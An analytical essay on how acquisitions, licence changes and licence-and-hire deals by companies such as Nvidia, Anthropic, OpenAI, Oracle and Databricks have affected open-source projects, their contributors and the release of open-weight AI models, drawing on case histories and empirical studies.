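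Astral has still continued to release software. It released a new version of uv in July (*Release 0.12.0*, 2026) and an experimental link between uv and ty in October. Sklenka (2026) said in *Bringing uv and ty together* that each tool should still work on its own and with other companies' software. Astral released the first full version of ty on December 1, and Marsh (2026) reports in *ty 1.0* that OpenAI now uses it by default for its own Python code. This gives OpenAI a reason to maintain ty, much as Claude Code gives Anthropic a reason to maintain Bun.

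Developers expected the Astral deal to go worse than the Bun deal, but only Bun's stable releases stalled. Boot.dev's *The AI Land Grab Looks Familiar* used a Claude model to classify comments about both deals on the forum Hacker News. The model rated 65% of the comments on Astral as negative, compared with 35% of those on Bun.

Boot.dev doubts that either buyer will close its tools, but worries more that features useful to the buyer will improve while the others stagnate. Bun 1.4 doesn't fit that prediction well. Bun (2026) reports that this version passes 1,517 more of the tests written for Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. That compatibility helps almost everyone who uses Bun. However, Anthropic had owned Bun for less than nine months by then, and MySQL did well under Oracle for most of a decade before the cuts.

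Neither purchase is strong evidence of what these buyers would do with model weights. Anthropic can give Bun away without losing sales, but a free Claude would compete with its main product. Anthropic also has a reason to withhold weights that the inequality leaves out. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that capable open-weight models are harder to control because nobody can recall or update them after release, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

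### Why Nvidia publishes models

Nvidia is the real company most like the invented chip maker. It publishes its main language models, called Nemotron, as well as models for robots and for simulating the physical world. With Nemotron 3, announced in December 2025, it also released some of the training data and training software.

Nvidia's licences have become less restrictive, and the one from April 2026 is irrevocable. This fits Nvidia's interest in selling chips, because a business is more likely to buy them for a model if it knows that nobody can withdraw the model later. Nvidia could not choose all the terms for its earlier Llama Nemotron models because it had built them from Meta's weights, so Meta's licence also applied.

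Publicly, Nvidia argues mainly that open weights benefit users and the United States. A July 2026 open letter, published by Microsoft and signed by Nvidia, says that open weights let organisations control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. Nvidia also founded the Open Secure AI Alliance that month, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need models they can inspect and run themselves. According to Axios, the commercial reason is that Nvidia gains from every model that creates demand for its chips. Signing the letter is weak evidence of a company's motives, since OpenAI and Google signed it too.

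Nvidia's deal with Poolside is better evidence because it cost billions. Nvidia made the deal to build an open-weight model that could compete with Chinese ones, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nvidia's $6b open-weight push highlights China's AI pressure* (Tao, 2026). Nvidia is also investing $1 billion in Poolside.

The $6 billion licence is a cost of building the model, so it belongs on the right-hand side of the inequality. Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 was about $216 billion, and it kept roughly 71% of that after the direct costs of its products. At that rate, $8.5 billion of additional sales would pay for the licence. That is about 4% of one year's revenue, and Nvidia could earn it over several years, so the deal makes sense even if Nvidia expects open models to add only a little to its sales.

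But a free model can also reduce some chip sales. OpenAI and Anthropic run their closed models partly on Nvidia's chips, and Axios points out that strong open models could reduce the two labs' profits. If the labs then bought fewer chips, the lost sales would lower G. The extra demand from a free model is also worth less when Nvidia is already selling all the chips it can get made, because it then mainly supports higher prices or later sales.

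### How an open model can still favour its owner

Nvidia can publish weights that anyone may use and still make them run best on its own chips. It trained the larger Nemotron 3 models in a compact number format called NVFP4, which its Blackwell chips process directly. Someone with another company's chips may have to convert the weights first and could lose speed or accuracy. Nvidia also offers containers called NIM, which package models with the software needed to run them. These work only on its hardware and need a paid licence for business use.

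None of this breaks an open licence. It resembles the cases in which the source code stayed public but the convenient, ready-to-run version came with conditions. Here, though, a competitor such as AMD may convert Nvidia's weights and publish a version for its own chips. The July letter lists competition between chips among the benefits of open weights. Favouring its own hardware too heavily could also hurt Nvidia. It might get a larger share of the extra spending on chips, but there would be less of that spending if the model was awkward to use on other hardware.

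A change of strategy is the more serious danger for people waiting for the next model. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, told Tao that Nvidia was supporting open weights to defend against Chinese models and might make this a lower priority once the competition eased. Tao writes for the Global Times, a state-run newspaper with an interest in crediting Chinese models for Nvidia's support. But the argument doesn't depend on its source, because Nvidia gains less from publishing its own models if other companies already supply good free ones that run on its chips.

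Nor does owning a complement settle what a buyer will do. Oracle acquired Sun's server business along with Solaris and closed Solaris anyway.

The forecast for Nvidia would change if it started making large profits from selling access to its own models. Each free release would then reduce those sales, as in the hypothetical access business. Nvidia could keep publishing small models while holding back its best one, and could still fairly be called a publisher of open weights.

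## What do contributors do after a takeover?

A buyer decides what a project publishes, but it can't make outsiders keep improving the code. Open-source projects rely on the owner's staff and on outside contributors, many of whom work on the code for another employer. *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies write more than 90% of the code in each release of OpenStack, a system for running cloud services. An outsider who leaves after a takeover may be an unhappy volunteer or an engineer whose employer competes with the new owner.

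The review collected 92 papers on companies in open source, most of them case studies. Case studies can't easily show whether people who left after a sale would have stayed without one.

### Projects that changed owners and projects that didn't

*Flourish or Perish?* (Chen, Jin and Xue, 2022) looks for a general effect of acquisitions on open-source contributions. It uses contribution records from GitHub and company data from SDC Platinum and Crunchbase, according to Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Examines How Acquisitions Impact Open-Source Software Contributions*.

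Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change after a sale with the change over the same period where no sale took place. Suppose outsiders made 100 commits (saved sets of code changes) a month to a company's projects before a sale and 130 afterwards. Over the same months, outsiders' commits to similar projects that kept their owners rose from 100 to 120. With these invented numbers, the estimated effect of the sale is

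(130 − 100) − (120 − 100) = 10

The estimated effect of the sale is 10 of the 30 additional commits, because the other 20 would probably have come anyway. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without a sale. The assumption fails if buyers pick companies whose projects are about to grow quickly. Researchers usually check that both groups followed similar trends before the sales, which makes the assumption more believable but can't prove it.

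Chen and colleagues found that outside contributors became more active after an acquisition, both on the acquired company's projects and on other open-source software. The company's staff did less on its projects and more on others, including the buyer's. Both groups shifted more of their effort to other projects, including the buyer's, when the buyer had open-source experience and its own projects resembled the acquired ones.

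Chen and colleagues attribute the increase in outside contributions to reduced uncertainty. People hesitate to put months of work into a project that may turn out to be poor or may not last. When a larger company buys the project, they learn that the company thought it worth paying for, and the buyer may bring resources that keep it going. Another possibility is that the staff moved to other work and outsiders had to fix what they left behind, and a count of contributions would go up in either case.

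After a takeover, a project can get more work from outsiders and still get less work in total. Suppose its staff make 900 commits a year and outsiders make 100. If the staff then make 10% fewer and outsiders make 20% more, the total falls from 1,000 to 930.

### What the buyer wanted

An average can also hide the fact that contributions rise after some acquisitions and fall after others. *Collaboration post-acquisition*, a study in the *Strategic Management Journal*, covers 143 acquisitions of companies that worked with partners on 298 open-source projects. Contributions from the acquired company and its partners tended to rise when the buyer wanted to protect a technology that complemented its own, along with the partners who worked on it. They typically fell when the buyer wanted to extract the technology and the employees for use elsewhere.

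Anthropic seems to have bought Bun to protect software it depends on, since Claude Code runs on Bun. A licence-and-hire deal is almost entirely a way to extract a company's staff and technology. OpenAI's purchase of Astral has elements of both, because the staff were to join the Codex team but OpenAI also uses Astral's tools.

The buyer's motive may not be the whole explanation. A buyer that mainly wants the engineers has little reason to avoid a company whose project is already fading, so some of those projects might have declined under their old owners too. Still, the buyer's plans for the staff seem a better guide to a particular project's future than the average effect of acquisitions.

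### MySQL under two buyers

MySQL changed owners twice in about two years. Johri, Nov and Mitra (2011), in *Cool or monster?*, reportedly found that participation in its community rose after Sun's purchase and fell after Oracle's. That would fit the idea that contributors' response depends on the buyer. But they presented the paper in February 2011, about a year after Oracle completed its purchase, so it can cover only the early reaction to Oracle.

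*Analyzing the Heartbeat of the MySQL Server* (Vural, 2025) counts the different names attached to commits in the MySQL code repository each quarter. The count peaked at 198 in the third quarter of 2006 and was down to about 82 in the last quarter of 2009, just before Oracle took over. Under Oracle it recovered to 135 in late 2017, then fell to around 75 by the third quarter of 2025.

The number of contributors fell by 123 between 2006 and 2025, but it had already fallen by 116 before Oracle took ownership. Some contributors may have left because they expected the takeover, since Oracle had announced the deal in April 2009 and Michael Widenius was already recruiting for MariaDB. That can't explain a decline that began in 2006.

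Commits peaked at over 26,000 a year in 2006 and 2007 and were still at about 22,400 in 2010, Oracle's first year. By 2024 they had fallen to about 4,700. Most of the decline in commits therefore happened under Oracle, although most of the decline in contributors came earlier. Neither count measures effort precisely. A commit can contain one line or thousands, and Oracle's habit of working in private and publishing in batches may affect how its work appears in the public record.

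Vural's count also doesn't separate staff from outsiders. The recovery to 2017 could consist largely of engineers Oracle hired, and the later fall largely of people it laid off. The figures are therefore a poor test of Chen and colleagues' result, which depends on that distinction. They also don't necessarily contradict Johri and colleagues' findings on the Sun years, because people can be more active in forums or report more faults while fewer of them write code.

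### What people said, and what they did

The research firm the 451 Group surveyed 347 users of open-source software in 2009, while Oracle was waiting for European approval to buy Sun, which owned MySQL. *Oracle Acquisition Could Hurt MySQL Use, Survey Says* (Prince, 2009) reports that 15% said they would be less likely to use MySQL if the deal went through, just over 6% said they would be more likely to, and 57.9% said they would keep using it when appropriate. Roughly a third thought Oracle should hand MySQL to an independent foundation, which campaigners were still asking for in 2026.

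Most of the open-source database users in the survey expected to keep using MySQL. Of these users, 82.1% used it at the time, 78.7% expected to be using it in 2011, and 72.3% expected to in 2014. The last two figures are forecasts, and some of the people who expected to leave would have had reasons unrelated to Oracle.

After Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018, Kula, Hata and Matsumoto posted a questionnaire in the forums and mailing lists of well over a hundred Linux and BSD projects for their paper *FLOSS != GitHub* (2021). Of the 246 respondents, 138 had stayed on GitHub, 75 had moved projects away, and 33 had never kept projects there. Of the 75 who had moved projects, 59% were sure that the acquisition was the main reason. That is about 44 people, or 18% of all respondents.

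Although 55% of respondents thought the purchase would harm their GitHub projects, 56% had stayed. Kula and colleagues sorted 61 written comments and found 30 negative, 28 neutral and three positive. Several people explained why they weren't leaving. One said that GitHub's greatest benefit, easy contribution across projects, would disappear if too many developers left. Another, from the mapping group OSGeo, had easily copied the group's code to its own server but couldn't move the bug reports and the history of proposed changes. Debian had little to move because it already ran its own servers.

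These communities had quarrelled with Microsoft for decades, and people with strong feelings were probably the most likely to answer the questionnaire. The finding that 31% had moved projects therefore can't be generalized to all GitHub users. GitHub was reporting more than 40 million users by the time of the paper, up from the 27 million mentioned in the questionnaire.

It is also unclear whether moving changed how much anyone contributed. Of those who had moved, 53% were neutral or had no opinion on this. In November 2019, Kula and colleagues wrote to 16 respondents to see if their views had changed after a year. The four who replied felt the same as before, but we can infer almost nothing about the other 242 respondents from so few replies.

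### Who leaves when the licence changes

Contributors have a stronger reason to leave if an owner also restricts the licence. In *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, Foster identified the employers of regular contributors to three projects before and after relicensing. Foster had to do much of this by hand, using LinkedIn, web searches and conversations with people in the projects, and so included only contributors with at least ten commits to Elasticsearch, or five to Terraform or Redis.

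| Project | Regular contributors on the owner's staff, before and after | Regular outside contributors, before and after | Outsiders' share of all commits, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 67 and 65 | 3 and 2 | 1% and 1% |
| Terraform | 21 and 24 | 2 and 2 | 1% and 1% |
| Redis | 6 and 7 | 12 and 0 | 54% and 0% |

The periods are a year on each side, except that Foster had only six months of data for Redis after the change.

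Elasticsearch and Terraform had almost no regular outside contributors to lose. Redis lost all of its regular outside contributors, including people from Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson. The drop is exaggerated a little because regulars are those who made at least five commits, which is harder to do in six months than in a year. Some of the earlier regulars made one to three more commits and then stopped, which Foster reads as finishing work in progress. Redis staff who made at least five commits accounted for 74% of the commits after the change. The rest came from people who made fewer than five each, so occasional outside help may have continued.

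Most of the Redis regulars went to Valkey, the fork that started eight days after the licence change. In its first six months, 29 people from 10 companies made at least five commits to Valkey, and 18 of them had worked on Redis. *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) extends the count to a full year, with 52 people from 13 companies, 22 of whom had worked on Redis. Most of the people added in the longer count were therefore new to the code.

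OpenTofu, the Terraform fork, had 31 contributors who made at least five commits in its first year, and none of them had contributed to Terraform before. They came from 11 organisations, and staff of one company, Spacelift, made over half of the changes. Three of the 31 worked for Red Hat, whose parent IBM was buying HashiCorp at the time.

OpenSearch depended heavily on Amazon. In its first year, seven Amazon employees wrote 80% of the new lines of code. Amazon's share fell to 63% in the year before it gave the project to the Linux Foundation. Nine people who had worked on Elasticsearch in the year before its relicensing later contributed to OpenSearch, so Amazon had some experience with the code.

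Users seem to have moved too. Foster roughly estimates use from GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, and copies made on GitHub. By that measure, use of the relicensed projects fell as some people switched to the forks, more so for Terraform and Redis than for Elasticsearch.

An earlier study, Koch's *Switching from Open Source to Cloud Protection License* (2023), found much less. Koch expected activity in MongoDB, Elastic and Redis projects to fall after relicensing, but it rose in some places and fell in others. More contributors left MongoDB's projects, but not those of the other two companies. The only consistent pattern across all three was that the companies' own employees made a growing share of the contributions. Koch judged the changes from charts of activity over time, with no comparison group, and could easily have missed small effects.

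Koch and Foster agree on Elasticsearch. Their results for Redis probably differ because Koch finished in March 2023, a year before Redis relicensed its core. Koch's thesis could therefore cover only the earlier license changes to add-on modules, which gave contributors from Amazon or Ericsson little reason to abandon the core.

None of these changes followed a takeover, although IBM later bought HashiCorp. They suggest what contributors would do if a new owner restricted the licence, but most of the buyers in Chen and colleagues' study may never have done that.

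### Do these results conflict?

Chen and colleagues found that outside contributors did more after acquisitions, but Redis lost its regular outside contributors, and there was little change among contributors to Elasticsearch and Terraform. The difference seems to depend on whether the owner took something away and whether any outsiders needed it. A company such as Amazon, which sold services based on Redis, couldn't keep improving a version it was no longer free to sell in the same way. If a buyer leaves the license terms unchanged, the same company can keep contributing and may welcome a richer owner.

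The famous cases also come mostly from owners who did take something away, whereas an average includes the quiet purchases too.

Before a takeover, it is fairly easy to check whether outsiders or the company's own staff made most of a project's commits in the past year. If most came from outsiders at large companies, a restriction would probably lead to a fork with experienced contributors. If the staff made nearly all of them, the outside reaction matters less than what the staff do next.

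That makes the shift of staff to other projects the more worrying half of Chen and colleagues' result. Output may also fall more generally. Gushchin found that a takeover announcement lowers the individual output of knowledge workers, and not only in the short term. An AI lab is the extreme case, because its staff do practically all the work of training the model.

### What happened when Meta gave up control of PyTorch

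Outsiders do contribute to the software used to build and run models, and the best evidence about them comes from a company giving up control of a project rather than acquiring one. Meta developed PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building and training neural networks, and released it as open source. In September 2022, Meta unexpectedly handed control of it to the Linux Foundation. The code remained as free to use as before, so any change in contributions should reflect the change in control.

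*Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) followed 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023. About a third worked for Meta and made over 70% of the commits. A further 964 worked for 72 other companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft. After the handover, participation from outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher. Meta's participation rose at first and then dropped sharply. The overall number of contributors increased only slightly.

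The increase in outside contributions came from chip makers. Companies that use PyTorch to build applications or sell cloud services contributed about as much as before. To check this, Yue and Nagle also compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, a similar toolkit that Google controls, and got the same result.

Their explanation is what economists call hold-up. A chip maker may spend a year making PyTorch run well on its chips, and that work is worth little anywhere else. If Meta later changed PyTorch to suit other chips, the work would be wasted. A chip maker that fears this will invest less. An application company has less at risk, because it mostly improves PyTorch for its own immediate use.

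The 72 companies made only 7.19% of all commits during the study, so even a 25% increase couldn't replace much of Meta's work. Nagle's research lab receives money from the Linux Foundation, which gained control of PyTorch, though the foundation had no role in the analysis.

A takeover usually replaces one controlling company with another, so it needn't make hold-up worse. It could if the buyer competes with the contributors. AMD, for example, would have reason to hesitate before adapting a toolkit to its chips if Nvidia had just bought the toolkit's owner. Yue and Nagle didn't test this, and there is some evidence that outsiders can be indifferent to a change of owner. In a thesis on how open-source projects evolve, de Waard found that a change in platform ownership had no significant effect on the other organisations involved. He also found that contributors stayed longer with projects sponsored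 by non-profits than by companies.

### How trust might show up around a model

Outsiders can't submit corrections to a model's weights the way they can to code, so if they lose faith in a lab's new owner, the signs will have to come from something other than their contributions.

Download counts are a poor measure of how contributors respond to a takeover. Downloading a model takes little effort, and people who distrust the buyer may even rush to get a copy in case the page disappears. Automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly also inflate the count.

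Derived models are better evidence of what contributors expect. Someone who fine-tunes a model and publishes the result has put time and computing power into it, much as a chip maker does when it adapts PyTorch. An open licence protects their finished work, but they may not want to build on a model that will have no successor. A fall in the number of people publishing derived models after a sale could mean that they doubt there will be another release.

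Interest in any model fades as better ones appear, so a simple before-and-after count would make almost every buyer look bad. Suppose people published 40 new models a month based on the hypothetical lab Marram's first model before its sale, and 25 a month afterwards. Over the same period, the monthly figure for similar models from labs that kept their owners fell from 40 to 30. The method Chen and colleagues used gives

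(25 − 40) − (30 − 40) = −5

The sale would account for five of the 15 contributors lost each month, and the model's ageing for the other ten. The comparison models would need to be about as old and as capable as Marram-1, and there may not be many like that.

If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, upload counts could overstate rival labs' trust in the platform. Some labs might publish elsewhere, but others might move their main releases to another site and keep copies on Hugging Face, just as some Linux developers use GitHub only for mirrors. Recording where each lab publishes first, and whether it updates both copies, would be a better measure of trust.

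Any such count needs a starting point from before the two companies agreed to the deal in September 2026.

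## What happened to open releases when AI labs were bought?

Larger companies bought MosaicML, Silo AI, Deci and Jina AI outright, and staff from all four went on to publish open weights under their new owners. Only Jina's releases kept their old licence. Adept and Poolside made licence-and-hire deals instead, and neither seems to have released an open model since, though Poolside's deal is only a few months old.

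### MosaicML: one more large model, under a stricter licence

MosaicML sold software and computing services for training AI models, and its own models were good advertising for both. In May 2023 it released MPT-7B, the first of its MPT language models, under the Apache licence. By late June the company claimed 3.3 million downloads, according to BigDATAwire's *Databricks’ $1.3B MosaicML Buyout* (2023), and had just released the larger MPT-30B. On June 26 Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing company data, announced that it would buy MosaicML for $1.3 billion.

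When Databricks agreed to buy MosaicML in 2023, the announcements suggested that open releases would continue. The deal's goal was to make open-source models more accessible to businesses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks acquires generative AI startup MosaicML in $1.3B deal* (2023). Databricks expected the entire MosaicML team to join and counted MPT-30B among the most popular open-source models. It had also released its own model, Dolly 2.0, under the MIT licence that April. Databricks completed the purchase on July 19 (Databricks, 2023).

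The team's next big model, DBRX, came out in March 2024. Databricks published the weights under a custom licence. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, and nobody could use DBRX or its output to improve another language model. Meta had put nearly the same limits in its Llama 2 licence the previous summer. The user threshold affects almost no one, but the ban on improving other models affects any developer who wants to train a small model on a large model's answers, which MPT-30B's licence allowed.

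Meta released Llama 3 about three weeks after DBRX came out, and developers largely stopped using DBRX. Databricks published no comparable successor in 2024 or 2025. Instead, it sold customers access to Meta's models, and later to Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

The stricter licence was Databricks' choice, since both it and MosaicML had used permissive licences before the deal. The lack of a successor to DBRX is harder to attribute to the acquisition. DBRX reportedly cost about $10 million to train, and a model that could compete with Llama 3 would have cost more. Databricks could sell its data services just as well with somebody else's free model. An independent MosaicML could have reached the same conclusion, because it too earned its money from services rather than from MPT.

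### Silo AI and Deci: new models on Meta's terms

Silo AI was a Finnish lab that trained models for the Nordic languages with researchers at the University of Turku. It released Viking 7B under the Apache licence in May 2024. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy the lab that July for about $665 million and completed the purchase in August.

Under AMD, the team and its university partners released Poro 2, a pair of Finnish-language models, in 2025. They had trained Viking from scratch, but they made Poro 2 by training Meta's Llama further on Finnish text, so Poro 2 came under Meta's licence.

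Deci, an Israeli company, specialised in making models run faster. Its software searched many possible designs for one that gave good answers with less computation. Deci released the language model DeciLM-7B in December 2023 and a model for writing code soon afterwards, both under the Apache licence. Nvidia bought the company in the spring of 2024.

Nvidia then released Llama-3.1-Nemotron-51B in September. Former Deci staff had helped shrink a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 51 billion parameters so that it would fit on a single Nvidia chip. The name "DeciLM" still appears in the file that describes the model's structure. Both Nvidia's own licence and Meta's terms applied to the weights.

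The teams that AMD and Nvidia bought both moved from an open-source licence to a custom one after the sale. But neither change shows that the buyer wanted tighter control, because the new models were built on Llama and so carried Meta's licence terms. Many independent labs also built on Llama in those years, since adapting a good model costs far less than training a new one. AMD and Nvidia could have paid to train new models without those terms, and Nvidia later did.

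The Deci purchase also disrupted downloads. Deci's software fetched the weights for its image-recognition model, YOLO-NAS, from the company's own server. That address stopped working after the sale, so programs that relied on it failed until users found the files elsewhere and edited the code. The model itself hadn't changed, but Deci's licence for the weights didn't allow commercial use, so a business couldn't keep using them as it could an Apache-licensed model.

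### Jina AI: the licence changed before the sale

Jina AI, based in Berlin, makes models for search. Its best-known models turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can find passages with similar meanings. Elastic, the search company that dropped the Apache licence in 2021, bought Jina in October 2025.

Jina had already tightened its terms before the acquisition, a step its users might have expected from Elastic given that history. It released its second generation of text models under Apache in 2023, but released the third in September 2024 under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Businesses had to pay for the third-generation models or use them through a paid service.

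Shortly before the sale, Jina released a model for sorting search results under the same non-commercial licence. The first model after the sale, jina-vlm, which answers questions about images, came out in December 2025 on the same terms. A fifth generation of text models followed in early 2026. Elastic made no publicly visible change to Jina's licences or releases.

Jina's 2023 models, released before Elastic bought the company, have an Apache licence, while its 2026 models, released after the purchase, have a non-commercial one. Someone who compared only these models would probably blame Elastic for the change, mistakenly. It is also easy to wrongly blame IBM for HashiCorp's licence change.

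### Adept: most of the builders left

Adept, a San Francisco company, wanted to build AI that could operate ordinary software for office workers. In the autumn of 2023 it released two open-weight models: Persimmon-8B, under the Apache licence, and then Fuyu-8B, which could read images such as charts and screenshots, under a non-commercial licence.

In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, along with other founders and staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to Adept's technology. Adept continued under new management and said it would now focus on products for businesses, because training its own general models would have meant spending much of its time raising money.

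Neither Adept, which kept the rights to its models, nor the people who left for Amazon appear to have continued open releases. Adept's last open model appears to have been Fuyu-8B. David Luan's group at Amazon released Nova Act, a system for operating web browsers, in March 2025, but without weights.

The deal can't fairly be blamed for all of that. Adept had published nothing open in the eight months before it, and said it could hardly afford to continue. It might have closed without Amazon.

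### Poolside before the deal

Poolside is a much stronger test, because it was releasing open models quickly right up to its deal with Nvidia. Eiso Kant and Jason Warner, a former chief technology officer of GitHub, founded it in 2023 to build models for programming. For most of its history it published no weights. On April 28, 2026, Kant and Warner announced its first open-weight model, Laguna XS.2, under the Apache licence. Poolside at first offered a larger model, Laguna M.1, only as a service, but by June it had published its weights under Apache too.

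Two more models followed in July. Laguna XS 2.1 was small enough to run on a good personal computer, and the larger Laguna S 2.1 had 118 billion parameters. Poolside released both under OpenMDW-1.1, a Linux Foundation licence specifically for models (Poolside, 2026; Poolside, *Laguna XS 2.1*). According to Air Street Press' *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1*, the licence lets people use, change and redistribute S 2.1 without paying royalties, and has no revenue threshold.

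Poolside trained and released Laguna S 2.1 in under nine weeks, according to its *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026). The company credits such speed to software it calls the Model Factory, which mixes the training data, tests alternative designs on a small scale, runs the training and scores the results. Poolside says its researchers can start an experiment in under an hour, whereas scheduling one used to take weeks. Nvidia paid to license the Model Factory, which does not come with the weights.

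### What Nvidia paid for

The terms of Poolside's deal with Nvidia became public in August through a letter to Poolside's investors. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) quotes the letter, which describes the deal as "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire" (a purchase made mainly to get the staff). Nvidia pays $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence, offers jobs to 109 employees and invests another $1 billion in Poolside. Kant, Warner and a third founder, Margarida Garcia, stay with the company.

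Poolside plans to distribute the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027, so that money won't pay for the next Laguna. The company itself will have Nvidia's $1 billion investment to spend, which values Poolside at $12 billion before the new money and so buys Nvidia a stake of about 7.7%. A stake of that size wouldn't normally let Nvidia decide what Poolside publishes, but investors sometimes negotiate a veto over particular decisions, and the contract isn't public.

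The $12 billion valuation may overstate the remaining company's health. Nvidia set it while negotiating a much larger payment to the same investors. If it includes the licence money that Poolside is about to give away, the rest of the company is worth roughly half that.

Nvidia made a similar deal with Groq in December 2025, reportedly for $20 billion. Dina reports that investors, again including Nvidia, valued the remaining company at $3.5 billion in August 2026. Groq has kept its cloud business running, but it already had a service to sell. Poolside's main achievement was a series of models, and Nvidia was offering jobs to the people who made them.

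In late 2025, Poolside had about six weeks to raise $2 billion to secure a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips, and it failed. It lost the cluster and concluded that it would soon struggle to compete with the leading labs. Without the deal, it might have kept releasing models of Laguna's size for a while, but it probably would have needed new money to continue for long.

### Who would release the next Laguna?

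Any future Laguna model should come from Poolside, because no reported term of the deal transfers the name and Poolside can still use its own software. On October 23, two months after the deal, Poolside still described itself as "committed to contributing" to open-weight models in the West, and the Laguna weights were still on Hugging Face.

The newest model on that page, however, was still July's Laguna S 2.1, and Poolside does not seem to have released a later one. It had released all its open models within twelve weeks, then none for at least the next thirteen. Three months between releases is normal for most labs, but clearly slower than Poolside's earlier pace.

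The obvious problem is staff, because Nvidia offered jobs to almost as many people as Poolside had in engineering and research. If nearly everyone accepted, Poolside has the software but only a handful of people who have used it to build a model. It can hire more, and $1 billion would pay many salaries. But a new team would need time to learn an unfamiliar system, and the best candidates can also choose to work at Nvidia.

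Nvidia is more likely to publish the next model made the way Laguna was. The engineers it hired are to work on its Nemotron family. On October 21, Briski (2026) announced two additions, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*. Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, a repackaged copy of Bolt, lists its licence as OpenMDW-1.1, the licence Poolside had chosen for Laguna S 2.1.

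Poolside probably contributed little to those two models. Two months is about as long as Laguna S 2.1 took from start to finish, but the engineers first had to change jobs and get the software running on Nvidia's machines. Nemotron 4 will be a better test. On December 1 Nvidia announced that the first model of that generation, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027 and be aimed at office work and programming, which was Laguna's speciality.

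A company that uses Laguna may well get a better free model next year under equally generous terms, but it will have less choice. Before August, Poolside and Nvidia decided separately what sizes to train and what to publish, and Poolside advertised that Laguna S 2.1 matched or beat Nvidia's much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra on some programming tests. The Poolside staff who might have offered an alternative if Nvidia stopped releasing open weights now work at Nvidia.

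A third company could also end up with the Laguna name. In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence from Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, and hired its chief executive and part of its research team. Three days later Cognition agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, including its product, brand and remaining staff. A company that bought Poolside in the same way would get the Laguna name and the Model Factory, but Nvidia would keep its licence. The new owner could choose different terms for any later Laguna models.

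### Reflection AI: still talking

Nvidia may do a similar deal with Reflection AI, a lab founded in 2024 by former Google DeepMind researchers Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou. Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, on October 5, 2026. Five days later the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy the company or invest more in it (Reuters, *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it*, 2026).

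Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, lists the reported possibilities as a full purchase, a licence-and-hire deal, a larger stake or a bigger supply of chips. Bloomberg's source mentioned only more investment or computing power, and said Nvidia and Reflection had not agreed any terms. The Financial Times' sources thought an agreement could come within weeks. Seven weeks later, on November 30, Mark (2026), in *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal*, still described the talks as early-stage, and there was no sign of a deal by the start of December.

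Whether Beam gets a successor could depend more on the form of the deal than on its price. Reflection trained Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, on rented machines. Riley (2026) reports in *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more* that Reflection pays SpaceX $150 million a month for computing capacity under an agreement that runs through 2029, and has ordered another $1 billion of capacity from the cloud company Nebius. If Nvidia bought Reflection outright, it would take over the staff and those contracts, which would give it the people and machines to train a successor. In a licence-and-hire deal, the contracts would normally stay with Reflection. It would then owe SpaceX $1.8 billion a year with few staff left to use the machines, unless Nvidia took on the bills or Reflection rented the capacity to someone else.

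A bigger investment from Nvidia would probably be best for future releases, because Reflection would keep its team and could afford its computers. Nvidia has already invested $800 million in Reflection, which released Beam while Nvidia was a major shareholder.

A licence-and-hire deal would appeal to Nvidia because it would probably avoid a long antitrust review, though that may now be less likely. The New York Times reported in September that the US Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to escape such a review. According to Constantin, an Nvidia spokesman replied that the deal showed "the American system working as designed".

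### Counting the outcomes

The table leaves out Reflection, which has no acquisition deal yet. It tracks releases by each lab's team rather than by brand, because former Deci staff now publish under Nvidia's name.

| Lab, buyer and form of deal | Open model before the deal | Next open model from the same team | What changed in the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MosaicML, Databricks, purchase (July 2023) | MPT-30B, June 2023, Apache | DBRX, March 2024, custom licence | Stricter, by the buyer's choice |
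| Deci, Nvidia, purchase (spring 2024) | DeciLM-7B, December 2023, Apache | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-51B, September 2024, Nvidia's and Meta's terms | Stricter, partly because the model came from Llama |
| Silo AI, AMD, purchase (August 2024) | Viking 7B, May 2024, Apache | Poro 2, 2025, Meta's terms | Stricter, because the models came from Llama |
| Jina AI, Elastic, purchase (October 2025) | A model for sorting search results, autumn 2025, non-commercial | jina-vlm, December 2025, non-commercial | Nothing |
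| Adept, Amazon, licence and hire (June 2024) | Fuyu-8B, October 2023, non-commercial | Apparently none | – |
| Poolside, Nvidia, licence and hire (August 2026) | Laguna S 2.1, July 2026, OpenMDW-1.1 | None from Poolside by late October 2026 | – |

All four purchased teams have since released at least one more open-weight model, but neither company left behind by a licence-and-hire deal has done so yet. None of the four teams used a looser licence for its next model, but only Databricks clearly chose stricter terms when it could have kept the old ones.

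The deals didn't take away anyone's right to use the models already published. The Creative Commons licence on the Adept and Jina models, like the Apache licence, is irrevocable as long as the user follows its terms.

All four labs published another model after they were bought, but four cases are limited evidence. If only half of all purchased labs did so, we would still see four out of four by chance one time in 16. These four labs were also fairly well known, and a buyer has more reason to continue a popular line of models than an obscure one.

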